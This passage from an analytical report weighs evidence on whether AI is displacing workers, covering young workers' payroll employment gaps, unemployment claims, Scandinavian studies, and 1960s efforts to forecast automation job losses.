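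A few states have added occupation to their wage records. Alaska has collected it for decades, and Louisiana now requires it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation's Jobs and Employment Data Exchange is developing a standard way for employers to send job details directly from their payroll systems. This could reduce the cost to employers, who would otherwise have to assign occupation codes themselves. But participation depends on the states, and as of 2026 no national set of wage records includes occupations.

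The codes would be useful only if they were accurate. If Larkfield classified its support workers as customer service representatives one year and insurance clerks the next, one occupation would appear to vanish and another to grow. The records would be more consistent if the state collected job titles and assigned the codes itself, though it would face the same difficulties as an analyst coding Microsoft's titles.

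Even good wage records would come too late to warn of layoffs. Larkfield's 90 workers would still appear in the records for the last quarter of 2026, because they worked on the first two days of October. The workers would first be missing from the records for January through March 2027, which employers in most states must file by the end of April, almost seven months after the layoff. But the records would show the support desk shrinking as people resigned and nobody replaced them. They would also show which of the 90 had found other work in the state, in what occupation and at what pay.

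## Testing whether AI is the cause

An analyst who sorts job losses by occupation may find most of them in jobs with high AI exposure scores. High interest rates or the end of the pandemic hiring boom could produce the same pattern, because both may have hit office jobs hard. No single test separates AI from these causes, but several together can narrow the possibilities.

### Five tests for an apparent signal

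| Test | What it can rule out | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Did the decline start as AI tools spread? | AI as the original cause, if the decline came first | Other events at the same time, or employers who hire less because they expect AI to improve |
| Is it larger where AI exposure is higher? | Causes that hit all occupations equally | Causes that fall hardest on the same occupations |
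| Does it survive controls for other causes? | Each cause that the analyst can measure well | Causes nobody has measured, and controls that remove part of AI's own effect |
| Does it appear between occupations inside one firm? | Shocks to whole firms or industries | Shocks to one department or one kind of worker |
| Does it follow adoption, firm by firm? | Anything that affects adopters and other firms equally | Firms that adopt AI because they already plan to shrink |

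Larkfield laid off only support desk staff, so a firm-wide slump is an unlikely cause. But to separate the effect of the AI system from that of losing a large client, an analyst would need to find insurers that experienced only one of the two.

The same problem exists nationally. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, so high interest rates and the spread of AI have largely coincided.

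### A gap among young workers

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, looked for displacement in ADP's payroll records. Their August 2026 revision covers 3.5 to 5 million workers a month through June 2026. They found no economy-wide displacement. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent from November 2022 to June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

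Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The gap is how far the exposed group fell short of keeping pace:

gap = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19 percent

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a 13 percent decline, using a model that adjusts for shocks to each firm. That figure isn't directly comparable with the current 19 percent gap, which comes from a simpler measure. On the simpler measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025, so it has widened by 4 percentage points since then.

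The losses are concentrated in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, rather than growing steadily with exposure. Compared with the least exposed fifth, young workers' employment growth was 4 points higher in the second fifth, 1 point lower in the third, 14.5 points lower in the fourth and 17.9 points lower in the most exposed. Only the last two differences are statistically significant. This looks more like a divide between two kinds of job than a steady response to AI, so other differences between those jobs could explain it.

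Data on how people use AI give stronger evidence. Using Anthropic's records, the researchers separated tasks that people hand over to Claude from tasks they work on with it. Where the measure of handing tasks over was one standard deviation higher, young workers' employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower. Working with Claude had no significant relationship with young workers' employment, and was associated with slightly higher employment growth for workers over 40. There is no obvious reason why interest rates would produce that pattern.

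### What the controls remove

Fortune (2026) reported in June that economists at Google had blamed interest rates for the decline, and that other critics had blamed over-hiring in technology, remote work and the pandemic. Brynjolfsson answered, "Whatever it is, it's not going away." He and his coauthors have tested most of these explanations. The table shows employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026 in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, in percentage points.

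| Control | Ages 22–25 | Ages 35–40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9\*\*\* | +0.1 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8\*\*\* | −1.1 |
| Suitability for remote work | −17.3\*\*\* | +1.5 |
| Share of job postings offering remote work | −15.2\*\*\* | +1.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1\* | +1.3 |
| Interest rates, remote postings and degrees together | −8.0 | +1.4 |

*\*Statistically significant at the 10 percent level; \*\*\*at 1 percent.*

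Controlling for interest rates barely changes the results. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, explain that occupations more exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, reacts strongly to rates and has little exposure to AI. But the measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries. It may miss the effect of the 2022 rate increases on software or finance, and it doesn't distinguish young workers from older ones.

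The evidence on whether remote work explains the link between AI exposure and junior hiring depends on the data. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online profiles and job postings, and found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied nearly the same method to ADP's records, but found that the link with AI survived and the link with remote work shrank.

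Of the three controls, education changes the estimate most, cutting it roughly in half. With all three, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of about 3. Whether to control for education depends on why graduates' jobs have weakened. The control is appropriate if pandemic schooling left recent graduates less prepared, but if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, it removes part of the effect the analyst is trying to measure. It is hard to tell from the data which explanation is right, because the least exposed fifth contains no occupation in which more than 35 percent of workers have degrees. But education can't be the whole explanation, since a gap also appears among occupations with few graduates.

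Over-hiring by technology companies can't explain the whole gap either. Removing computer occupations leaves the estimate essentially unchanged, and removing technology firms makes it only slightly smaller. The same result counts against another explanation, a tax change that raised the cost of employing developers from 2022 by making companies spread their deductions for software development over several years.

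Other industries may have over-hired too. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. Some of that rise probably came from lockdown losses in other jobs, not from extra hiring in offices. The relative gain had disappeared by November 2022, and the exposed occupations have since fallen about 17 points further. If they were only returning to normal, the decline should have stopped in late 2022. Companies that hired too many 23-year-olds in 2021 might have recruited unusually few for a while afterward, but this explanation becomes weaker each year, because those recruits were about 28 by 2026.

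A general hiring slowdown is a more serious alternative. Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, still argued in June that young people were struggling because of the low-hire, low-fire job market, according to Fortune. Even without AI, a slowdown could hit exposed occupations harder because more of their workers start at 22 or later, after college, so the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in those jobs falls quickly when hiring slows. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they see a similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, although the younger group is small and its figures are volatile.

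### Inside firms and outside ADP

Comparing occupations within the same firm gives smaller and less stable estimates. In the current data, young workers' employment falls by about 7 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations and about 11 percent in the second most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed fifth. Both declines are statistically significant. Under the stricter sample rules of the 2025 version, the estimated decline for the most exposed fifth is 5.3 log points in the current data, down from 11.7 in that version, and is no longer significant. (For small changes, a log point is close to one percent.) The estimate for the second most exposed fifth remains large and significant.

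The researchers attribute much of the sensitivity to improvements in how they match job titles to occupations and fill in missing codes. A forecaster using the within-firm result therefore needs to know which version of the data produced it. The most exposed jobs also show a smaller decline than the next group, which fits poorly with AI as the cause.

Adjusting for shocks to firms also changes the timing of the decline. In their February 2026 note, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that with this adjustment the decline becomes significant only in 2024. They accept that other factors caused at least part of the earlier decline. Someone relying on the simple payroll gap in 2023 could therefore have warned about AI too early, even if AI contributed later.

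The gap is much smaller in the national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in ADP's records but 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant, in the American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where the difference exceeds 20 points in both. They differ most on education, health and public administration. There, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs fell behind employment in the least exposed jobs in ADP's records, but grew much faster in the survey.

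Some of the disagreement between the survey and the ADP payroll data may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey's answers. Young people may also have found AI-exposed jobs at employers outside the ADP sample. If so, the payroll data would correctly show fewer jobs at the sampled firms but overstate the loss across the economy.

The researchers can't test adoption firm by firm because ADP removes the firms' identities, so they compared states instead. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19 percent in the states that use Claude most relative to the size of their labor force, and the drop was smallest in the states that use it least. This fits an AI explanation, but states that use a lot of AI also differ from other states in their industries and in how much they hired during the pandemic.

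### Claims that rose before ChatGPT

Frank and colleagues used monthly data on unemployment claims from January 2015 through October 2025. Workers in occupations exposed to AI are usually much less likely to claim benefits than other workers. That advantage grew during the pandemic, began to shrink in early 2022, and disappeared in some quarters from 2023 to 2025. But unemployment risk in the most exposed occupations stopped rising soon after ChatGPT's release. If AI had been causing more and more layoffs, the risk should have kept rising.

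Frank and his coauthors tested whether interest rates could explain the change. Their model lets the effect of AI exposure on unemployment risk vary with the federal funds rate, the short-term rate that the Federal Reserve targets:

effect of exposure on log₁₀(risk) = −0.467 + 0.075 × interest rate

At an interest rate of zero, a fully exposed occupation has 10^(−0.467), or 0.34, times the risk of an unexposed one, so its risk is 66 percent lower. At 5 percent, the ratio is 10^(−0.092), or 0.81, so its risk is only 19 percent lower. Rising interest rates could therefore account for most of the change even if AI contributed nothing.

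The researchers added terms that let the effect of exposure change after ChatGPT's release. When they left out the link between exposure and interest rates, risk in a fully exposed occupation seemed to rise by about 82 percent relative to an unexposed one. When they included that link, the estimate turned slightly negative and was no longer significant, and the AI terms added less than 0.1 percentage points to the share of variation the model explained.

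This is a strong reason not to treat everything that changed after November 2022 as an effect of AI, but it is much weaker evidence that interest rates were responsible. The federal funds rate had exceeded 3 percent in only two months of the data before ChatGPT's release, so the model has almost no examples of high rates without ChatGPT. The model also fit the data almost equally well without the link with interest rates, explaining 39.5 percent of the variation, compared with 39.9 percent for the full version. Frank and his coauthors acknowledge that the model can't identify causes. The Federal Reserve also raises rates in response to the labor market, which makes cause and effect harder to separate.

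A statistical search for sudden changes in the claims data finds one in April 2022. The method requires at least 12 months between changes, which limits how precisely it can date them. For the two most exposed groups, it finds changes in April of 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2023. Because it places one in April 2022, it can't place another in November 2022. The April 2022 change also appears in the least exposed occupations, which suggests that something was affecting the whole labor market.

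Alaska, California and Washington don't fit the national pattern, because unemployment risk for computer and mathematical workers there increased after ChatGPT's release. Frank and his coauthors accept that timing can't rule out a contribution from AI in these states. But California and Washington have large technology industries, so the end of over-hiring could explain the increase there equally well.

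### Why the two studies need not conflict

An employment gap can open among young workers without a rise in benefit claims. Suppose an occupational group has 97,000 employed people, 8,000 of them aged 22 to 25, and another 3,000 people claiming benefits, which makes its unemployment risk 3 percent. If employers leave enough vacancies unfilled to cut the number of young workers by 19 percent, 1,520 jobs disappear. The people who would have taken them are mostly new entrants who can't claim benefits, so the number of claimants stays at 3,000. Unemployment risk rises only to 3.05 percent, and only once the annual employment figures reflect the loss.

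The claims data also sort jobs into only 22 broad groups, and they end in October 2025, before most of the growth in AI agent use. The payroll data continue for another eight months, but much of the divergence had already occurred by July 2025, when the gap was 15 percent.

However, Frank and colleagues also found, using LinkedIn profiles, that the graduating classes of 2021 and 2022 took a smaller share of the jobs most exposed to AI than earlier classes had at the same stage, and that the shortfall began before ChatGPT. The 2022 class was also underrepresented in better-paid jobs generally. This suggests a weak market for graduates that was not specific to AI. The profile data end in December 2024, so they can't show why the payroll gap has kept growing since then.

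Frank and his coauthors argue that the payroll study partly supports their view, because the employment gap it found widens gradually instead of opening at ChatGPT's release, and shrinks after controlling for education. The Stanford team replies in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) that the gap kept widening well after interest rates peaked, and that exposed young workers had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022. It also says it can't yet determine how much of the gap AI caused.

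Both sides therefore accept that some deterioration came before ChatGPT, and they disagree mainly about what has sustained it. The payroll evidence is stronger on this point because it covers the workers most likely to be hurt by reduced hiring and continues into 2026. But it is better evidence of a continuing problem in exposed jobs than of AI being the cause.

The Brookings review calls the evidence inconclusive and says it is too early to claim that AI has harmed particular groups. It covers earlier versions of both studies, so it doesn't include the latest payroll data. Its broader objection still applies: the effects of earlier technologies often took years or decades to appear in economic data, because businesses first had to reorganize. The review also cites a study that used the government's household survey and found that unemployment rose less in more exposed occupations. But that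 survey's sample is too small to rule out the payroll study's result.

### Evidence from Swedish and Danish employers

Sweden's central bank began raising interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. *Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) uses that gap to separate the effects of the two events on 4.6 million job advertisements. After the rate increase, postings in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 12 percent relative to the rest. After ChatGPT's release they fell by another 6 percent, which could be chance (p = 0.11). The result depends partly on how exposure is scored, since more of the decline comes after ChatGPT's release when the score by Eloundou and her coauthors is used.

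Lodefalk and his coauthors found a different pattern in employment when they used records of all Swedish employees to compare occupations within the same employers. By the first half of 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 5.5 percent relative to less exposed ones, while employment of workers over 50 had risen by 1.3 percent. The decline accelerated from 2024, about when the American payroll gap became significant after adjusting for shocks to firms.

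Because the results from the two countries agree, the finding is less likely to be an accident of ADP's sample. Still, the Swedish occupations were already following different trends before ChatGPT, and the researchers don't know which employers used AI. They also note that a Finnish study with the same employer-level design found no effect.

In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces about chatbot adoption for *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026). They covered 11 exposed occupations and matched the workers' answers to official records of hours and pay. Employment of young workers had fallen in several of these occupations, as in the United States. But it had not fallen more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, even when the employer also provided its own chatbot and training.

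The Danish estimates are precise enough to limit how much of the decline chatbots could explain. About 43 percent of workplaces encouraged their use. At those workplaces, the largest fall in young workers' share of employment that fits the data is about a third of a percentage point. The most that adoption could have contributed across all the workplaces is therefore:

0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points

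The actual fall was about 0.6 points, so adoption explains less than a quarter of it. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that the rest may be due to economic conditions or to hiring freezes by employers that expected AI to improve. They also found that 85 percent of chatbot users spent the time they saved on other tasks, which may help explain how chatbots could raise productivity without job cuts.

This is the best evidence against chatbots as the main cause of the early decline, but it doesn't rule out an effect of later AI systems. The employment records end in December 2024, and encouraging staff to use a chatbot is very different from installing a system that answers customers by itself. An employer that stopped hiring because it expected to buy such a system would count as a non-adopter if it didn't yet encourage chatbots. Employment in the comparison group would then shrink too, which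 would hide an effect of AI.

The way Hosseini and Lichtinger identified adopters may also explain why they found fewer junior workers at American companies that adopted AI. Companies that advertise for AI specialists are probably changing their work more deeply than a typical Danish workplace that encouraged employees to use chatbots.

### What would separate AI from a downturn

The most persuasive evidence would be that jobs decline after each employer adopts AI, even though employers adopt it at different dates, while jobs hold steady at similar employers that haven't adopted it. Suppose 100 insurers install AI support systems in January 2027 and 100 similar insurers do so a year later. During 2027, the number of young support workers falls by 12 percent in the first group and 4 percent in the second. A downturn that hit both groups equally could explain 4 points of the first group's decline,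 leaving 8 for adoption. If adoption is the cause, the second group should show an extra fall in 2028. Adoption would be a much less convincing cause if the number of young support workers had already been falling faster in the first group in 2026.

An analyst should also check whether the work is still being done. In a downturn, for example, insurers sell fewer policies and get fewer questions from customers. If AI is replacing workers, insurers can answer as many questions as before with fewer people. Moving the jobs abroad would have the same effect, so the analyst would also need records of how many questions the AI system answered.

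No public American source combines all this information. Frank and colleagues call for data that link workers to their employers' actual use of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues want frequent records of all employment that include each worker's age and occupation. State wage records with occupation codes would provide part of this, but researchers would still need to know when each employer adopted AI and for which tasks.

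A weaker test is possible with existing data. If the interest-rate explanation is right, exposed occupations should regain their advantage in unemployment risk when rates fall. In Frank and colleagues' model, a fully exposed occupation's risk is 19 percent lower than an unexposed one's when rates are at 5 percent, and 43 percent lower when rates are at 3 percent. If rates fell that far and the advantage didn't return, the interest-rate explanation would be much less convincing. But AI would not be the only other possible explanation, and unemployment claims would still miss the jobs that employers left unfilled.

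## Earlier attempts to foresee automation from official records

American officials were trying to predict job losses from automation sixty years before ChatGPT. They also ran programs that investigated, one employer at a time, why people had lost their jobs. Today's proposals for tracking job losses from AI use many of the same methods.

### The search for automation in the 1960s

In May 1961, President John F. Kennedy told Congress that large-scale unemployment during prosperity would be intolerable. Four days later he sent it a bill to retrain workers displaced by automation, according to Kremen's *MDTA*, a history on the Department of Labor's website. The resulting law, the *Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962*, mainly paid for training, but it also required the Secretary of Labor to establish "techniques and methods for detecting in advance the potential impact" of automation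 and other economic changes.

To help meet that order, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) studied 40 industries that employed 33.8 million people, or 58 percent of nonfarm workers. For Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technological Trends in Major American Industries* (1966), its staff read trade journals and company reports, visited plants and interviewed about 250 officials. They then sent drafts to 453 experts, and nearly 400 replied. Their reasoning about each new technology amounts to this:

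labor saved in the industry = labor saved in the task × task's share of all hours × share of output made the new way

If a machine halves the labor in a department that accounts for 20 percent of an industry's hours, and companies making half the industry's output install it, the industry needs 5 percent less labor for the same output. Employment then falls only if output grows by less than about 5 percent. The staff rarely had the statistics for this calculation, so they mostly relied on judgment.

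The Bureau expected employment to rise by 1970 in 17 industries, fall in 13, and change little or unpredictably in the other 10. Of the 30 forecasts of a rise or fall, 28 matched the direction in which the industry's employment had moved between the late 1950s and 1964, so anyone who assumed that these trends would continue would have made the same 28 forecasts. The exceptions were foundries and pulp and paper, where the Bureau expected a decline to reverse.

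The 1966 study correctly identified coal as an industry that machines were changing, but most of the job losses had already happened, and the change had been evident to miners for ten years. Employment in bituminous coal mining fell from 436,100 in 1948 to 127,600 in 1963, according to Labor Secretary Willard Wirtz's testimony in the U.S. Senate's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964).

Insurance was a harder case. Leon Greenberg, who directed the Bureau's productivity research, told the same Senate subcommittee that large insurers already had computers and that document-reading devices could reduce the need for keypunch operators. He expected fewer openings for routine clerks, but said the extent would depend on how fast the industry grew. Two years later the Bureau predicted that total employment at insurers would rise. Both predictions could be right, so an analyst watching only the industry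 total would have missed any loss of clerks' jobs.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics acknowledged that the timing of many changes was hard to predict. Its forecasts also assumed 3 percent unemployment in 1970, but the rate averaged 4.9 percent that year. A recession could therefore make a forecast of automation's effects wrong, even if the staff had correctly judged the effects of each machine.

Greenberg also tried to measure past job losses. For each manufacturing industry, he compared the change in the number of production workers between 1957 and 1961 with the change in labor needed per unit of output. If employment fell by 10 percent and labor per unit fell by 6 percent, his method would attribute roughly six-tenths of the loss to higher productivity and the rest to lower output. Industries that shrank lost 1,323,000 production jobs in all, and he associated 747,000 of them, or 56 percent,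 with productivity.

Greenberg's estimate isn't a count of jobs lost to automation, because productivity also rises when workers gain skills or factories run closer to capacity. He told the senators that nobody could measure technology's impact precisely, and his figures were already three years old when he presented them. But his method has an advantage for studying AI because it doesn't depend on what employers say about their motives.

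### What the 1966 commission concluded

Congress wanted a broader answer, and in August 1964 it created a commission whose 14 members included union leaders, the economist Robert Solow and the head of IBM. The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress' *Technology and the American Economy* (1966) concluded that automation had not caused the high unemployment of the previous decade. The commission blamed weak demand, and its argument rests on simple arithmetic. To keep unemployment from rising, the economy has to grow by:

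productivity growth + labor force growth − decline in working hours

For the following years, the commission expected productivity to grow by 2.8 percent a year and the labor force by 1.9 percent, while hours fell by 0.3 or 0.4 percent. Output therefore had to grow by more than 4 percent a year to keep unemployment from rising. Between 1953 and 1960 it had grown by only 2.4 percent a year, and the commission calculated that another 0.4 percentage points would have been enough in that period.

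Events supported this view. After a large tax cut in early 1964, unemployment fell from 5.1 percent that August to 4.0 percent as the commission finished its work and 3.8 percent when the report came out, according to Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014). Companies kept automating during this time. The least educated workers also gained the most, though extra demand should have helped them least if machines had made unskilled workers unemployable. In 1965 unemployment fell from 7.6 to 5.9 percent among people with eight years of schooling or less, but only from 1.5 to 1.4 percent among college graduates.

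This is strong evidence about national unemployment, although spending on the Vietnam War contributed to the fall. It is much weaker evidence about particular jobs, as the commission said. It thought technology helped determine which people lost their jobs, while demand determined how many were out of work and for how long. A few occupations can therefore suffer serious job losses while national unemployment is low, as might happen today.

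The commission also discussed an "early warning system," meaning advance notice from employers. Managers objected that notice would help competitors and lead workers to leave early or put in less effort. The commission cited research suggesting that the fears about workers were largely unfounded, especially if those who left early lost their severance pay. It also wanted local employment offices to publish forecasts for the next one to ten years. In December 1973, Congress repealed the 1962 order to detect automation's effects in advance, according to the U.S. Code's *Manpower Development and Training Program*. Federal law didn't require notice of mass layoffs until the WARN Act took effect in 1989.

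The commission found it hard to separate technology from other causes of job loss, and added that the precise cause might not matter to a displaced worker or even to a policymaker. That is true if the government helps everyone who loses a job, but not if help depends on the cause.

### Asking employers after a mass layoff

The mass-layoff counts that GAO compared with WARN notices came from the Mass Layoff Statistics program, which also recorded why employers had cut jobs. The state contacted a private nonfarm employer once it had 50 unemployment claims against it in five weeks. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the state then asked how many people had lost their jobs, why, and whether the employer expected to recall them, if the job losses lasted at least 31 days.

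Larkfield would have received such a call if 50 of its 90 dismissed workers had claimed benefits within five weeks. The same was true of Tarnbrook. Its 450 dismissals required no WARN notice, but the program had no one-third rule. However, the call came after the layoff, and the reasons appeared in quarterly reports, so the reason for dismissals on October 2 could not have been published before January.

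*Table 2. Reason for layoff*, from a 2012 Bureau of Labor Statistics release, groups automation with other production-specific reasons for layoffs. The table below gives figures for two of the three quarters that Table 2 covers. The Bureau withheld the production group's figures for the third.

| Reason employers gave | Layoffs, quarter A | Workers, quarter A | Layoffs, quarter B | Workers, quarter B |
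|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack work or weak demand | 166 | 21,063 | 135 | 17,725 |
| Cutting costs or raising profits | 61 | 7,084 | 52 | 9,947 |
| Reorganization | 53 | 7,746 | 59 | 11,233 |
| Bankruptcy | 26 | 3,668 | 16 | 2,557 |
| All production reasons, including automation | 33 | 4,369 | 16 | 2,469 |

These figures limit how large automation's share of layoffs could have been. Slack work, organizational changes, financial problems and production reasons together accounted for 386 layoffs in quarter A and 339 in quarter B. Even if automation had caused every layoff in the production group, its share would have been less than 9 percent in quarter A and less than 5 percent in quarter B. The true shares were lower still, because employers also gave other reasons, such as disasters. Slack work alone accounted for 16 percent of extended mass layoffs nationally from 1996 to 2006, according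 to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Reasons for extended mass layoff events in the New York area, 1996-2006* (2008).

Greenberg had associated 56 percent of the losses in shrinking industries with productivity. The two figures cover different periods and events, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much employers left out. But there are good reasons to think employers' answers undercount technology as a cause.

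An employer can have several true reasons for a layoff. In 2007 the Bureau of Labor Statistics added "cost control/cost cutting/increase profitability" to its list of reasons, according to its *Improvements to Mass Layoff Economic Reasons*. Larkfield bought its AI system to cut costs and reorganized its support desk around it, so it could truthfully have chosen cost cutting, reorganization or automation. Changing the list can also move layoffs from one reason to another even if employers' motives stay the same.

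Technology can also destroy jobs at companies that never adopted it. The Bureau pointed out in 1966 that firms with cheaper methods may take business from high-cost plants, which then close. Suppose Larkfield's savings let it lower its premiums, and a rival insurer loses customers and dismisses 60 people. The rival would truthfully report weak demand. Asking the rival about its own use of AI would not reveal the connection, and neither would New York's checkbox.

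The program could at least add questions as new concerns arose. In 2004, when people feared that companies were sending jobs abroad, the Bureau began asking whether layoffs involved moving work to another place or another company. Such moves accounted for a small share of the workers laid off, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005). This question was more specific than asking the general reason for a layoff, and an equivalent for AI would ask which tasks a system had taken over. The Bureau also published the reasons alongside workers' demographic characteristics and the industry and location of the layoffs, as in *Extended Mass Layoffs in 2005*.

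The program ended in 2013 because of across-the-board federal spending cuts, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Mass Layoff Statistics*. Its failings as a measure of automation played no part in the decision. The proposed federal Clarity Act would again collect information from employers about why jobs were changing, but only about AI. The old program had the advantage of asking about every cause, so analysts could compare them. States still process the unemployment claims it relied on, so a new version could use them too.

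### Certifying trade as the cause

Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal government itself investigated why workers had lost their jobs. Congress created the program in 1962 to help workers who lost their jobs because of imports. The original law required proof that tariff reductions were the major cause of increased imports and that those imports were the major cause of the job losses. The government approved no workers' petitions until 1969, a result that, like New York's count of AI layoffs, reflected the test more than the economy.

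The Trade Act of 1974 relaxed the standard, requiring only that imports had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs. The law defined this as being an important cause but not necessarily more important than any other. A group of three workers or their union could petition. The Labor Department then looked for job losses or the threat of them, falling sales or production, and rising imports of competing goods. It requested confidential figures from the employer and often asked the employer's customers whether they had switched to imports. Later amendments also covered companies that moved production abroad and some of their suppliers.

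Whether Larkfield's workers were certified would depend on the standard used. Suppose, as before, that the company would have made 60 of its 90 dismissals anyway after losing its largest client. AI would not be the major cause of the dismissals, but the other 30 might well be enough to show that it had contributed importantly. Because the program certified groups, all 90 workers would get the same decision, so a count of certified workers would include either 60 people too many or 30 too few.

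From 2002 the Department had 40 days to decide a petition. If one had been filed when Larkfield's notice appeared on August 10, the decision would have been due by September 19, about two weeks before the layoffs. The Department sometimes missed the deadline, but it could in principle finish investigating the cause before anyone lost a job.

The Department also made mistakes in its investigations that would matter for job losses from AI. For years it rejected petitions from many software workers because it didn't count software as an "article" unless it was on a physical medium such as a disk. It changed this policy in 2006, after workers challenged its decisions in court. The economist Benjamin Hyman later found that some investigators approved petitions more readily than others, so similar groups of workers could get different results.

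Certifying AI as a cause of job loss would be harder in one respect than certifying imports, because an AI system's records stay inside the company that bought it. Imports leave customs records, and customers can say whether they bought them. An investigator with legal power to demand the company's records could get a much better answer than a checkbox provides.

Workers who could get benefits would also have a strong reason to blame AI for their layoffs, whereas an employer in New York gains nothing by reporting it as a cause. Petitions would still miss people who were never hired. The number of certifications would also depend on how many workers knew about the program, so an advertising campaign could raise it even if displacement had not increased.

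The Department stopped investigating new petitions in July 2022, when its authority expired. That year Gresser and Maag proposed reviving the program for all displaced workers, whatever the cause of their job loss. According to the Progressive Policy Institute, the new program would serve about a million people a year at a cost of about $6 billion, or $6,000 each. Nobody would have to prove why a job had gone, which would put the commission's 1966 remark into practice. But the government would no longer have a reason to collect evidence about causes, so researchers would lose a source of data.

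### The 47 percent estimate

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. They and other researchers first labeled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. The two then used a statistical model to relate those labels to nine O\*NET measures of abilities that machines lacked, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable, and Frey and Osborne called anything above 70 percent high risk.

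The 47 percent estimate was the share of American workers in occupations that technology might be able to automate, perhaps within a decade or two, not a forecast of how many would lose their jobs. Melanie Arntz and her coauthors later allowed for differences in the tasks people do within the same occupation, and put the American figure at 9 percent. An occupation can look automatable on average even if most people in it also do things a machine can't.

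Total employment rose from 147.7 million in 2013 to 170.0 million in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This doesn't disprove the estimate, since people who lost automated jobs could have found others. Employment in individual occupations is a better test.

In 2022, Michael Handel, a sociologist at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), examined whether AI and robots would eliminate vast numbers of jobs within 10 to 20 years. He compared employment in 2008 and 2018 in 11 occupations that people considered at risk. Employment had risen in many of them, according to *AI Hasn't Been So Bad for Jobs*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. BLS described the result as "little evidence of dramatic trends," both in past employment and in its own projections.

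Handel's check is good evidence that the predicted losses had not begun on a large scale by 2018. It provides little evidence about the AI systems that came afterward. Half of the ten years he examined came before Frey and Osborne published their estimate, and 11 well-known examples can't test a ranking of 702 occupations. Frank, Ahn and Moro tested the ranking more broadly and found that it explained almost none of the variation in unemployment risk through 2020.

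Even a correct ranking would not say when the jobs would go. Each occupation has one probability, with no date attached, and adoption can take a long time. The 1966 commission had asked the researcher Frank Lynn to trace 20 major innovations from discovery to commercial use:

| Period | Discovery to recognized commercial potential | Further time to first commercial use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
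| 1885–1919 | 30 years | 7 years | 37 years |
| 1920–44 | 16 years | 8 years | 24 years |
| 1945–64 | 9 years | 5 years | 14 years |

The economist Edwin Mansfield studied how 12 innovations spread. After the first company adopted one, it took between 1 and 15 years for half the firms in the industry to follow. The sample is small and covers older technology such as locomotives and bottling machines, and companies can adopt AI software much faster than they could replace a steel mill. But the wide range means that someone who had known in advance exactly which jobs an innovation threatened could still have been 14 years out on when half the firms would adopt it.

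### What official projections can and can't show

The BLS also projects employment for every occupation about ten years ahead. The projections help students choose careers and colleges plan courses, and they combine expected growth in each industry with judgments about how its mix of jobs will change. Recessions can make them very inaccurate. *Employment by occupation* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2007) projected 166.2 million jobs in 2016, up 15.6 million from 2006. The actual number was 156.1 million. Later revisions to the 2006 figure account for about 1.6 million of the gap, but even on the revised figures, employment grew by only 7.1 million, less than half the projected increase. Employment had fallen by 8.4 million between 2007 and 2010, during the financial crisis and its aftermath.

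Analysts who measure displacement as a shortfall from an expected number of jobs risk mistaking a forecasting error for an effect of automation. An analyst who compared employment in 2016 with the 2007 projection would have found 10 million missing jobs and could have blamed automation. The recent estimate of 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs carries the same risk.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its reasons for expecting changes in individual occupations. For example, it projects that sales managers will make up a smaller share of staff at car dealers because more people will buy cars online. These reasons make the projections easier to check than a single risk score. If the share of sales managers falls even though online car sales have stalled, the Bureau will have predicted the decline correctly but for the wrong reason.

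The Bureau has started to account for AI in the same way, one occupation at a time. In its projections for 2023–33, it expected the number of customer service representatives to fall by 5 percent and the number of software developers to grow by about 18 percent. Both occupations have high exposure scores, but their projections differ because the Bureau also considers demand, and it expected companies to want much more software. It also assumed that AI, like earlier technologies, would change employment gradually.

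That assumption makes the projections less useful as a warning. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026) projects that total employment will grow by 3.1 percent, to 175.2 million in 2034, but gives no figures for the years in between. A sudden loss of jobs in 2027 followed by a recovery could lead to the same 2034 total as ten years of slow growth.

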